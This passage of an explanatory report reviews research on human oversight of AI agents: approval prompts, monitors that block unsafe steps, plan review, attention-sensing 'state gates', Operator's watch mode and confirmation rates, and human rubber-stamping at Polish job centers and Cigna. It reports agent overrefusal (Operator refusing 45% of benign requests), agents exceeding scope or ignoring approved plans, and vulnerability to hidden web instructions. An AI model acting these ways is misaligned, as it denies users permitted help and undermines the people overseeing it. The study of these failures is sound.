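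The ledger can show a limit only if the user has set one. In the tests of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, most out-of-scope actions broke limits that nobody had told the agent about.

### The monitor behind the ledger

In the study with volunteers, every consequence statement was correct. A real product would need a monitor, a program that works out the consequences by itself. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs on 120 unsafe steps and 120 safe ones. It flagged 107 of the unsafe steps, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. Of the safe steps, it wrongly flagged five and reported insufficient evidence for two.

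These results give the monitor a d' of about 3, well above the 1.77 for people using the ledger. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different cases, but it raises the question of why the monitor should pass its findings to a person instead of blocking the step.

Hossain and colleagues also tested blocking, with two small open models carrying out tasks, some of which contained attacks. When the monitor blocked every step that it flagged or couldn't assess, unauthorized effects fell from 43.3% of the attacked runs to 5.0% for one model and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

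Blocking became much more disruptive when the monitor received only part of the record, and the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, letting the monitor block clear violations and sending a person the cases it can't assess, with a statement of what is missing. A user may well know whether a file contains only totals even when the monitor can't determine this.

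### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. They first watched 12 people use its standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

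The researchers then designed a new display that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve other people used both displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came from people wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 out of 24.

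People who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average with the new display, compared with 3.6 without it. The difference is large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but it is based on 11 missed errors per display and could plausibly be close to zero. If the difference is real, it matters because confident people have less reason to check again later.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks were to blame. They based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got one. The ledger avoids this particular problem by using recorded events and giving no verdict. Confidence also matched accuracy slightly better among ledger users than among people with the full log. But the ledger users never saw a wrong consequence statement, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed one. Hossain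 and colleagues call for a test with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Asking people to approve a whole plan also gives them wider context, and it reduces the number of prompts. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, but that doesn't show whether they can spot a bad one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a simulated everyday assistant with 248 people. Each person handled six tasks, such as repaying a credit card, setting alarms and booking a flight. The assistant's plans were flawed for three of the tasks and good for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to use them as written.

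Participants who couldn't edit the plans said they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans, averaged across tasks and groups, and about 13% of the good ones, so their distrust didn't distinguish between the two (d' of zero). Some of the flaws did little harm. The imperfect credit card plan still led to the right result about three-quarters of the time. In a currency task, however, the user wanted two exchanges and the plan put both into one step, so the assistant carried out only one. Every attempt with the unedited plan failed, yet only about 16% of the people who had to use it said they distrusted it.

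Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. In the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it made good plans worse, and average plan quality across all six tasks fell slightly. Supervising the individual steps helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. The plan for that task was good, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out, an error that reviewing the plan could not have prevented.

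The plan's form may be part of the problem. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

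Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which turns a plan into a document that the developer can comment on and edit. It separates the assumptions the agent has evidence for from those it doesn't. It highlights unusual decisions and ends each phase with criteria for checking the work. Sixteen developers used it for one task and their agent's ordinary plan mode for another.

With Waypoint, developers averaged 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode. They asked for more tests and corrected more of the software's intended behavior. They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the software and the plan. The study contained no planted flaws, so it can't show whether the extra time helped anyone catch a bad plan.

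Waypoint's clearest benefit came after approval, when agents carried out the plans. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments developers had added with Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. Most of the commitments they didn't follow in the ordinary mode were for testing and other checks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of commitments differed, but it shows that approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, some people still treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

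In the invoice example, the user would have been right to approve a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals. The assistant departed from that plan only after reading the vendor's note. Plan approval therefore still needs software that compares later steps with the plan and prompts the user when they no longer match.

### Making people think before they answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave suggestions and explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

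In the first version, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. The researchers compared these with two ordinary displays, which showed the suggestion and its explanation at once.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary displays and 27% with forcing. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the damage from bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as with the ordinary displays (56%).

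People tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chose its approval screen by customer satisfaction might reject a version that protects people better. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others on the strictest measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. The two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

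The second version seems the easiest to adapt to an assistant. Before showing a list of messages to delete, the assistant could ask what the user wants to keep. Someone who answers "anything about travel" gives the software a limit to check against, even if they never read the list. An extra "Are you sure?" requires no new thought. But Buçinca and colleagues tested choices about food, not approval prompts, and each person answered only 26 questions. The 30-second wait may also lose its effect if people learn to look at something else until it ends.

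### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The redesigns so far assume that people could judge the requests well if they had the right information and enough time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing current agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

Their argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about the situation when something goes wrong. The machine handles routine cases and leaves the person the rare, difficult ones. An agent's user also has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal, and it produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them.

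Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to judge or train an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on those approvals will reward such summaries, which make careful review even less likely. Changing the appearance of warnings slows habituation, but it wouldn't break this loop if their text became steadily more persuasive.

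The evidence for the argument is uneven. Studies of prompts show that attention falls within a session or over a few weeks, but some of it returns after a break. Mitchell and colleagues base their separate claim about a lasting loss of skill largely on research into other uses of AI, such as students writing essays, and on what people say about their own experience. They present the feedback loop as a potential risk and don't demonstrate it in a working product.

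Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it would fail. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that better tools would help, but say people must still have the energy and skill to use them. The study results fit this partial agreement, since more information reduced unsafe approvals in the ledger study, but a better layout did not change the catch rate in the Magentic-UI study.

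Besides cognitive forcing, Mitchell and colleagues propose grouping related actions for review and letting software check whatever doesn't need human judgment. Beyond the screen, they suggest that employers require breaks, rotate supervisors, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for output alone. Employers could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that keep falling while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the data to judge staff.

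#### Planted test requests

One proposal would directly measure how often people catch faulty requests. The software would occasionally insert a request with a known fault and record whether the person refused it. If the person approved it, an employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's trial with professional testers used a similar method.

Results for an individual user would build up slowly. Suppose an assistant plants one faulty request a week and the user catches half of them. After ten weeks, the 95% margin of error on their catch rate would be about 31 percentage points either way. After a year, it would still be about 14 points. More frequent tests would narrow the margin sooner but would also add to the prompts that wear people out. A company could combine results from thousands of users to compare two screens, but that wouldn't measure how careful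 any one user is.

Planted requests might also improve attention, because they make bad requests less rare and let people learn from their misses, as the programmers in the study of silent faults seemed to do. But people might also dismiss a real danger as another test. Mitchell and colleagues don't test planted requests or their other remedies, but they call for experiments on them.

Many of these measures also need an employer. Someone using an assistant at home has nobody to rotate with and is unlikely to set aside time to practice sorting mail without it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by Data & Society, the research institute where Passi works, objects to making users the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents. It holds the companies that build agents and those that deploy them jointly responsible. For a home user, that would mean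 the developer has to limit the number of prompts, record what the assistant does and test whether its approval screen helps people catch mistakes.

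## Automation that depends on the user's state

At home, software could do part of what an employer does for a tired supervisor by detecting that the user has left, is busy or is exhausted, and changing what the assistant does. These conditions, along with distress, are called user state. A confirmation gate waits for the user's answer, while a state gate checks whether the user is able to give one or to supervise work already under way.

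A state gate has four parts:

- an estimate of the user's condition, such as the seconds since their last tap or a fatigue score from 0 to 100
- a threshold at which the assistant stops
- a threshold at which it may resume
- a fallback for the time in between, such as pausing, postponing a question, or asking for stronger confirmation than a click

The thresholds for stopping and resuming should be well apart. If an assistant stopped at a fatigue score of 70 and resumed at 69, a score that wavered around 70 would keep switching it on and off. Resuming only below 50 prevents this.

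The simplest use of a state gate is to stop when nobody is watching, because the software only has to estimate whether the user is there. To postpone a question while the user is busy, the software must guess how disruptive an interruption would be. The most intrusive use is to withhold an action when drink, exhaustion or distress may have impaired the user's judgment, because the user has asked for that action.

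### Operator and its watch mode

Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had a watch mode for email services and other sites where mistakes could do more damage. In this mode, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task on returning.

Watch mode was one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before finishing an action with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. It declined some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and stock trades. When a site needed a password or card details, the user took over the browser, and according to OpenAI's launch post, Operator took no screenshots of what the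 user entered.

To measure how often the agent made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without these safeguards on 100 typical everyday prompts, and it made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. In those five, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, removed email labels in bulk twice, ordered the wrong food, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

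OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It doesn't explain the calculation, but in a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Because the two figures are so close, the 90% estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake once Operator asks. But a user who sees a prompt for the medication reminder still has to notice that the date is wrong. If users caught 60% of mistakes, about the rate for people who approved every action in Yan's simulated day, confirmations would stop 0.92 × 0.60, or 55%, of them. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, confirmations would stop about 13%.

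OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares two versions of Operator with ChatGPT agent, the successor that OpenAI launched in July 2025.

| | Operator, first model | Operator, o3 model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

Confirmation rates barely changed, and small differences between them mean little. When OpenAI introduced the o3 version, it reported rates of 94% for that model and 92% for the first one, both higher than the later figures. ChatGPT agent did much better on the most important actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI also considers the overall rate of 91.0% an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures.

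These figures cover questions that should have been asked but weren't, and leave out needless ones. In a standard test of requests that a model should accept, Operator refused 45%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

#### What watching can and can't do

ChatGPT agent kept watch mode at launch. Once the agent entered a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, the user had to stay present for the rest of the task. OpenAI said it might revisit this later.

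Watch mode was also supposed to protect against hidden instructions on web pages. In 31 test scenarios chosen because older versions had been vulnerable to them, the final Operator model was susceptible in 23%, compared with 62% without any protection. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and noted that a separate monitor had caught it and that watch mode covered it too. But watch mode would only have ensured that the user had the page open, and they could still have missed the attack.

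A user can satisfy watch mode by occasionally moving the mouse while watching television. OpenAI's system cards don't report any test of whether users in watch mode caught more mistakes. The nearest evidence is the earlier study of manipulative websites, in which people overseeing Operator usually didn't notice the manipulation, even though they had little else to do.

Watching an agent also uses up the time it is supposed to save. Futurism compared this to supervising a grandparent on Facebook, and quoted a Reddit user who called Operator "simply too slow". The user also complained that Operator sometimes failed to ask for help when it clearly needed some.

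### Agents that work while the user is away

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) now carries a notice that it is outdated. The company's newer products don't need the user to stay present. Its workspace agents for organizations run in the cloud and, according to OpenAI, can keep working while their users are away from work. ChatGPT Work, a product for longer assignments, has scheduled tasks that people can monitor from their phones, according to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*.

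OpenAI launched dots in September 2026. Its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can look for things to do without waiting for a request. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. The dot would then check the store's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves.

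Dots keep some of Operator's safeguards. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot prepares a food order and waits for approval before placing it. Users still have to change passwords themselves. They can watch and redirect a dot's work on a screen called Activity View, but the dot can work while they are away.

Other controls substitute for the user's presence. When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it has only tools that read information. Users can write Custom Rules that forbid an action or require approval for it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act.

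OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how much an automatic check can reduce the need for someone to be available. In an illustrative internal snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 potential interruptions and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask a person about the other three. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

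Since December 2, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password. Operator's takeover mode also kept passwords from the model, but the user had to be there to type them. A single approval can give a dot access to an account for work it does hours later, so the user needs to consider everything the dot could do there.

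The defaults have also changed quickly. Dots were off by default for large organizations on the Enterprise plan in September, but were on by December.

An absent user still has to answer the remaining questions later. If a dot runs all day and saves its requests for the evening, the user may come home to a dozen at once. Saving the requests avoids interrupting the user, but people tend to stop reading when they have to answer a dozen in a row.

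### What cars have taught about monitoring attention

Driver monitoring is the best-tested kind of state gate. Many cars can steer and control their speed on a highway while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over. The driver's job is like that of someone in watch mode, but the driver has far less time to react.

Cars use sensors to estimate a driver's attention. A torque sensor detects small movements of the steering wheel, and a touch sensor detects hands on the rim. A camera can track where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and how often the eyelids close. Each of these sensors can miss inattention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone or look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

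When the estimate falls too low, the car typically shows a message, then adds a sound or a vibration, and finally slows down. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, rates these safeguards. For its top rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds of inattention, and begin an emergency slowdown within 35 seconds if the driver doesn't respond. It must then keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. In its first ratings, in 2024, IIHS tested 14 systems and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

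Monitoring changes what drivers do, though not always in the intended way. In another study published in 2024, IIHS had 14 people drive a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. After the first week, fewer warnings escalated because drivers had learned how the sequence worked. IIHS concluded that they had adapted their behavior to make room for distracting activities.

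The study was small and covered one car, but the problem could easily arise with an assistant. If the assistant asks "Are you still there?", users will learn to tap "Yes" without looking at the task. A question about the work itself, such as which of two recipients should get a file, is harder to answer without thinking. It also takes more effort, so an assistant could save such questions for points where a mistake would matter.

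Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to warn drivers who look away from the road for more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds or 6 seconds at lower ones. All new cars have also had to warn drowsy drivers since July 2024. The rules don't require the car to stop, so they improve the estimate of the driver's state without making the car's behavior fully depend on it.

A 2021 US law required the road safety regulator to mandate technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The regulator missed the law's November 2024 deadline. Such technology would make whether and how a person can drive depend on their state, and it would have to be extremely accurate because nearly all the drivers it checked would be sober.

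An assistant can usually pause between steps without harm, whereas slowing down on a highway can itself be dangerous. This makes a cautious check of the user's state easier to justify for an assistant handling email than for a car, as long as nothing urgent is waiting.

### Choosing when to ask

A confirmation prompt can arrive during a meeting or at the end of a long day. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes et al., 2025) cites research in which radiologists searched images less systematically as mental fatigue built up. If approval works similarly, an assistant could get better answers by waiting until its user is less tired.

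Horvitz's LookOut already treated interruptions as more harmful when the user was absorbed in other work. But an assistant can also treat a heavy workload as a reason to interrupt. In another part of the food-order demonstration, the dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals. The user may welcome that suggestion, but could approve a request to delete files just as hurriedly if it arrived at the same moment.

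Postponement works only for actions that can wait. An assistant could wait until morning to delete old newsletters, but a train ticket may sell out by then. The assistant should check a postponed action again before asking for approval, because the situation may have changed overnight.

In the app store experiment, students were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of at least a day, which indirectly supports waiting. But the researchers had fixed the schedule in advance. A product that decided when to ask by estimating fatigue would also depend on how accurate its estimates were.

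#### How often a fatigue alarm would be right

Suppose an assistant has a fatigue detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 80% of the moments when the user is tired and correctly leaves alone 90% of the moments when they are alert. The user is tired for 10% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the detector would produce these results:

| | User tired | User alert | Total |
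|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms (47%) are correct. The detector is wrong in 10% of the cases where the user is alert, but those cases are so common that false alarms outnumber true ones.

Whether the detector is good enough depends on how many more bad requests the user catches because of it. Suppose 1% of requests are bad, whether or not the user is tired, and the user catches 60% of bad requests when alert but only 30% when tired. Of the ten bad requests in every 1,000, one arrives while the user is tired. The detector flags it 80% of the time, and waiting until the user is alert raises the chance of catching it by 30 percentage points. The assistant therefore postpones 170 requests to catch an expected 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 more bad ones, or about 700 postponements for each extra catch.

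That would not be worthwhile for newsletters, but it might be for large payments, because each catch would prevent more harm. A larger share of the detector's alarms would also be correct if it ran only when fatigue was common. If the user were tired for half of all requests after midnight, 89% of the alarms in those hours would be correct.

How the assistant handles a flagged request matters as much as how accurate the flag is. A false alarm usually does little harm if it only delays a request until the next morning, but it could leave someone stranded if the assistant refuses to book a ride home at 2 a.m.

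### When judgment may be impaired

Google tried a simple version of this idea in 2008 with Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail experiment meant to stop people from sending late-night emails they would regret. By default, it was active late at night on weekends. Anyone sending an email during those hours first had to solve a few simple arithmetic problems within a time limit. Users could change the hours and the difficulty.

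Mail Goggles used the time of day to make a rough guess at the user's state, then tested the user with arithmetic problems. The problems could catch someone too drunk to add, but a sober person in a rage would pass, and a rested person who was slow at arithmetic might fail. The delay could still give people time to reconsider. Google published no trial of whether the feature prevented regrettable emails. Gmail's "Undo Send", which followed in 2009, holds every email for a few seconds without estimating the user's state.

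#### Proposals for more sensitive assistants

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, propose assistants that would follow a person's condition over long periods, using sensors, wearables and past interactions. They criticize current computer-using agents as insensitive to fatigue, stress and overload. The proposed assistants would predict how the person might respond to different kinds of help, then choose among the options that respect consent, safety and the user's control, taking into account how uncertain the prediction is and whether the step can be reversed.

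In their opening example, an older adult misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten it, been confused, had side effects or deliberately refused it. A reminder helps someone who forgot but could become harassment for someone who refused. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to infer impaired judgment from behavior. Someone who suddenly asks an assistant to cancel all their appointments may be in distress, or may have decided to take a holiday.

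Ding and colleagues want routine, reversible tasks to run with little supervision but expect high-stakes decisions to involve more explanation, consent or help from another person. An assistant built this way might draft a resignation letter at 1 a.m. but suggest waiting until morning to send it. The paper proposes a framework and a research agenda but reports no user trial, so it offers no evidence that such an assistant would judge people's states correctly.

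#### Matching advice to recovery after a crisis

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how well an assistant adapts its advice to a person's state after a mental health crisis. They did not test whether the assistant should carry out actions, but the timing problem is similar, because help that suits someone who has recovered may be wrong for someone still in danger.

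The researchers built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people. Each simulation ran for 60 sessions, with a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through. They varied the kind of crisis, the user's tone and other factors to produce 14,256 simulations.

With the help of mental health professionals, Min and colleagues defined four stages of recovery. In the acute stage, a person needs immediate support. They then settle, become open to next steps, and finally rebuild their routine. The simulated user had to show signs of progress in two separate messages to move up one stage, while any new crisis sent them straight back to the acute stage. Like separate thresholds for stopping and resuming, this rule requires more evidence to conclude that danger has passed than to recognize it.

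The researchers then judged whether each piece of advice fitted the stage. For instance, urging someone in acute distress to start long-term therapy generally counted as premature, unless the user had asked about it. Offering only calming exercises to someone ready to make plans counted as lagging.

In conversations about a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's turns with advice were premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations. The share was highest when recovery had stalled, at 18.4%, compared with 10.1% when the user was making steady progress. The assistant also gave advice that lagged behind the user's recovery. This was true of 41.6% of its advice to users who were ready for more after an anxiety crisis they didn't mention again.

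Making the assistant more cautious would not fix both problems. In some of the simulated recoveries, premature advice was rarer but lagging advice was more common. A cautious assistant can also leave out help that people need. After anxiety crises that users didn't bring up again, the assistant omitted something the clinicians expected in 82.7% of sessions. Across all the crises, it most often omitted following up and suggesting a plan. A state gate that can only hold things back does not prevent these omissions.

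Users' tone also affected how often the assistant gave advice. Simulated users who usually wrote in an upset tone received advice in 65.4% of the assistant's turns, compared with 69.4% to 72.8% for other tones, and the assistant more often responded to them with questions and affirmations. Their advice was slightly better timed, so this wasn't necessarily a fault, but it shows that an estimate based on messages can depend on a person's style as well as their needs.

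No live users took part in the simulations. Reviewers found the simulated messages about as faithful to each persona as the real ones (87.9% and 88.0%), which supports the realism of the everyday conversations. But the crises followed scripts, and the study can't show how advice at the wrong time would affect a person. Testing that directly would put vulnerable people at risk, which is why the researchers used simulations.

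### Privacy, paternalism and limits set in advance

The three uses of a state gate require very different amounts of information. Watch mode only has to detect whether the user is active on the page. Detecting fatigue may require a camera or a wearable device, and detecting distress may involve analyzing private messages. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists monitoring to identify vulnerable users as a research priority. Such monitoring is meant to protect users, but it creates a sensitive record that an employer, an insurer or a thief might want.

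European rules for cars offer a partial model. They require systems that monitor drowsiness and distraction to process data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterward and keep it from third parties. An assistant could similarly estimate fatigue on the user's own device and send only "ask later" to the rest of the software. It should also keep the estimate out of long-term memory. Otherwise, it could record a bad night as "User makes poor decisions when stressed", and that entry could affect conversations for months.

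Good privacy protection leaves open whether the user or the assistant should decide. Adults are generally free to make decisions while tired, sad or angry, and some decisions can't wait until they feel better. A detector may also be wrong more often for people who differ from those it was trained on, such as night-shift workers or people whose disability affects their speech or movement. Min and colleagues took the user's wishes into account by not counting most kinds of early advice as premature when the user had asked for them. A state gate could similarly tell users why it has paused and let them continue, perhaps after typing the payment amount or the recipient's name.

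Users can avoid much of the sensing by setting limits in advance. Someone might tell their assistant to hold any purchase over $100 made after 11 p.m. until morning, and to delay every late-night email to a former partner. Applying these rules requires only the time, the amount and the recipient. Users choose the restrictions when they can think clearly about them, as Mail Goggles users did when they turned the feature on.

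These rules work only if they delay or block an action. In Yan's experiment, most people who wrote standing rules chose "ask", which left the decision until the prompt appeared. Someone worried about their judgment at midnight would then still be deciding at midnight. The same problem arises if they can cancel the rule then with one tap. The assistant could apply stricter limits at once but wait a day before relaxing them.

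A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong too. The user may need to replace a canceled flight at 1 a.m., or the former partner may be looking after their sick child. Exceptions for travel and emergencies would cover some of these cases, and a trusted friend could release a held action in others. The user would still sometimes be stuck with a rule that made sense when they set it. But they would know which rule caused the problem and could change it, which is much harder with a hidden estimate of their mood.

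## Officials and insurers who sign off machine decisions

Private users answer approval prompts in between other things. Other people approve proposals from software as a job, and their employers could give them the training, time and authority to do it well. But reviewers at Polish job centers and at the US health insurer Cigna got little of this.

### Poland's job centers

In 2014, Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* links the system to efforts to make job centers more efficient after the financial crisis. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, also by Niklas, explains how it worked. Staff recorded eight facts at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. They then held a computer-based interview with questions that sounded open, but they had to match each answer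 to a fixed list, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. The program calculated a profile from the resulting 24 data points, and the clerk could accept or refuse it.

About 30% of people were placed in the third profile, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, this placement formally excluded them from most programs that help people back into work.

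Early statistics suggest that clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. A low override rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but the job centers had little faith in this system. In the government's evaluation, 44% said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective. It also found it potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile.

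The clerks had just interviewed each person and could notice things that no option on the list described. However, they mostly lacked the time to think about individual decisions, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Accepting the computer's answer was safer for the clerk, even when it was worse for the person being assessed. The labor ministry presented the profile as advice but also wanted offices to make decisions in a more standardized way, which every override undermined.

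The 1% figure may understate the clerks' influence. They chose which option matched each answer, so they could have steered the result before the computer calculated it. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied between offices and that decisions were sometimes adjusted to what the unemployed person expected.

Unemployed people had no right to learn how the computer had classified them, challenge the result or demand that a human reconsider it. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system, but its reason was that the government, instead of parliament, had decided what data the system could use. The government then proposed a law to abolish profiling by December 2019.

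### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Internal records showed that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

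One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Even a conscientious doctor could not have reviewed that many claims individually.

Former Cigna employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Two others said the claims lacked basic information such as race and gender. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't report any penalty for refusing to sign a denial, but a doctor who stopped to open a file would have looked slower on the scorecard.

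Careful review would also have defeated the financial purpose of the process. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, expecting to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At that cost, fully reviewing each denial would have been more expensive than paying the claims.

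In a public reply, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the resulting denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It also said that medical directors review claims where the codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them. It added that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that a doctor's office can resubmit the claim with a corrected code.

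The 94% figure is irrelevant because it covers claims that never reach a doctor, and the dispute is about the other 6%. Cigna has a better argument, which is that a doctor may have little to add to the software's comparison when, for example, a policy covers vitamin D tests only for listed diagnoses. But then the doctor's signature also adds little, and the company could openly tell patients that software had rejected the claim.

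The case that opened ProPublica's article suggests that a doctor's review could have improved the decision. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a doctor would find a deficiency by testing for it. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients get that far, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

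### The lawsuit so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the patients argued that software had decided instead. Cigna replied that doctors had made the decisions, because the patients' complaint described doctors using the software.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects that reading of the plan. The judge wrote that even wide discretion to interpret the plan's terms would not allow Cigna to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court allowed some of the patients to continue with two claims. One is for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run the plan in its members' interests. The other, under California's unfair competition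 law, relies on a state statute that the patients say requires licensed physicians to decide what is medically necessary. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. An insurer can therefore break a promise about who decides claims even when it is right to deny them.
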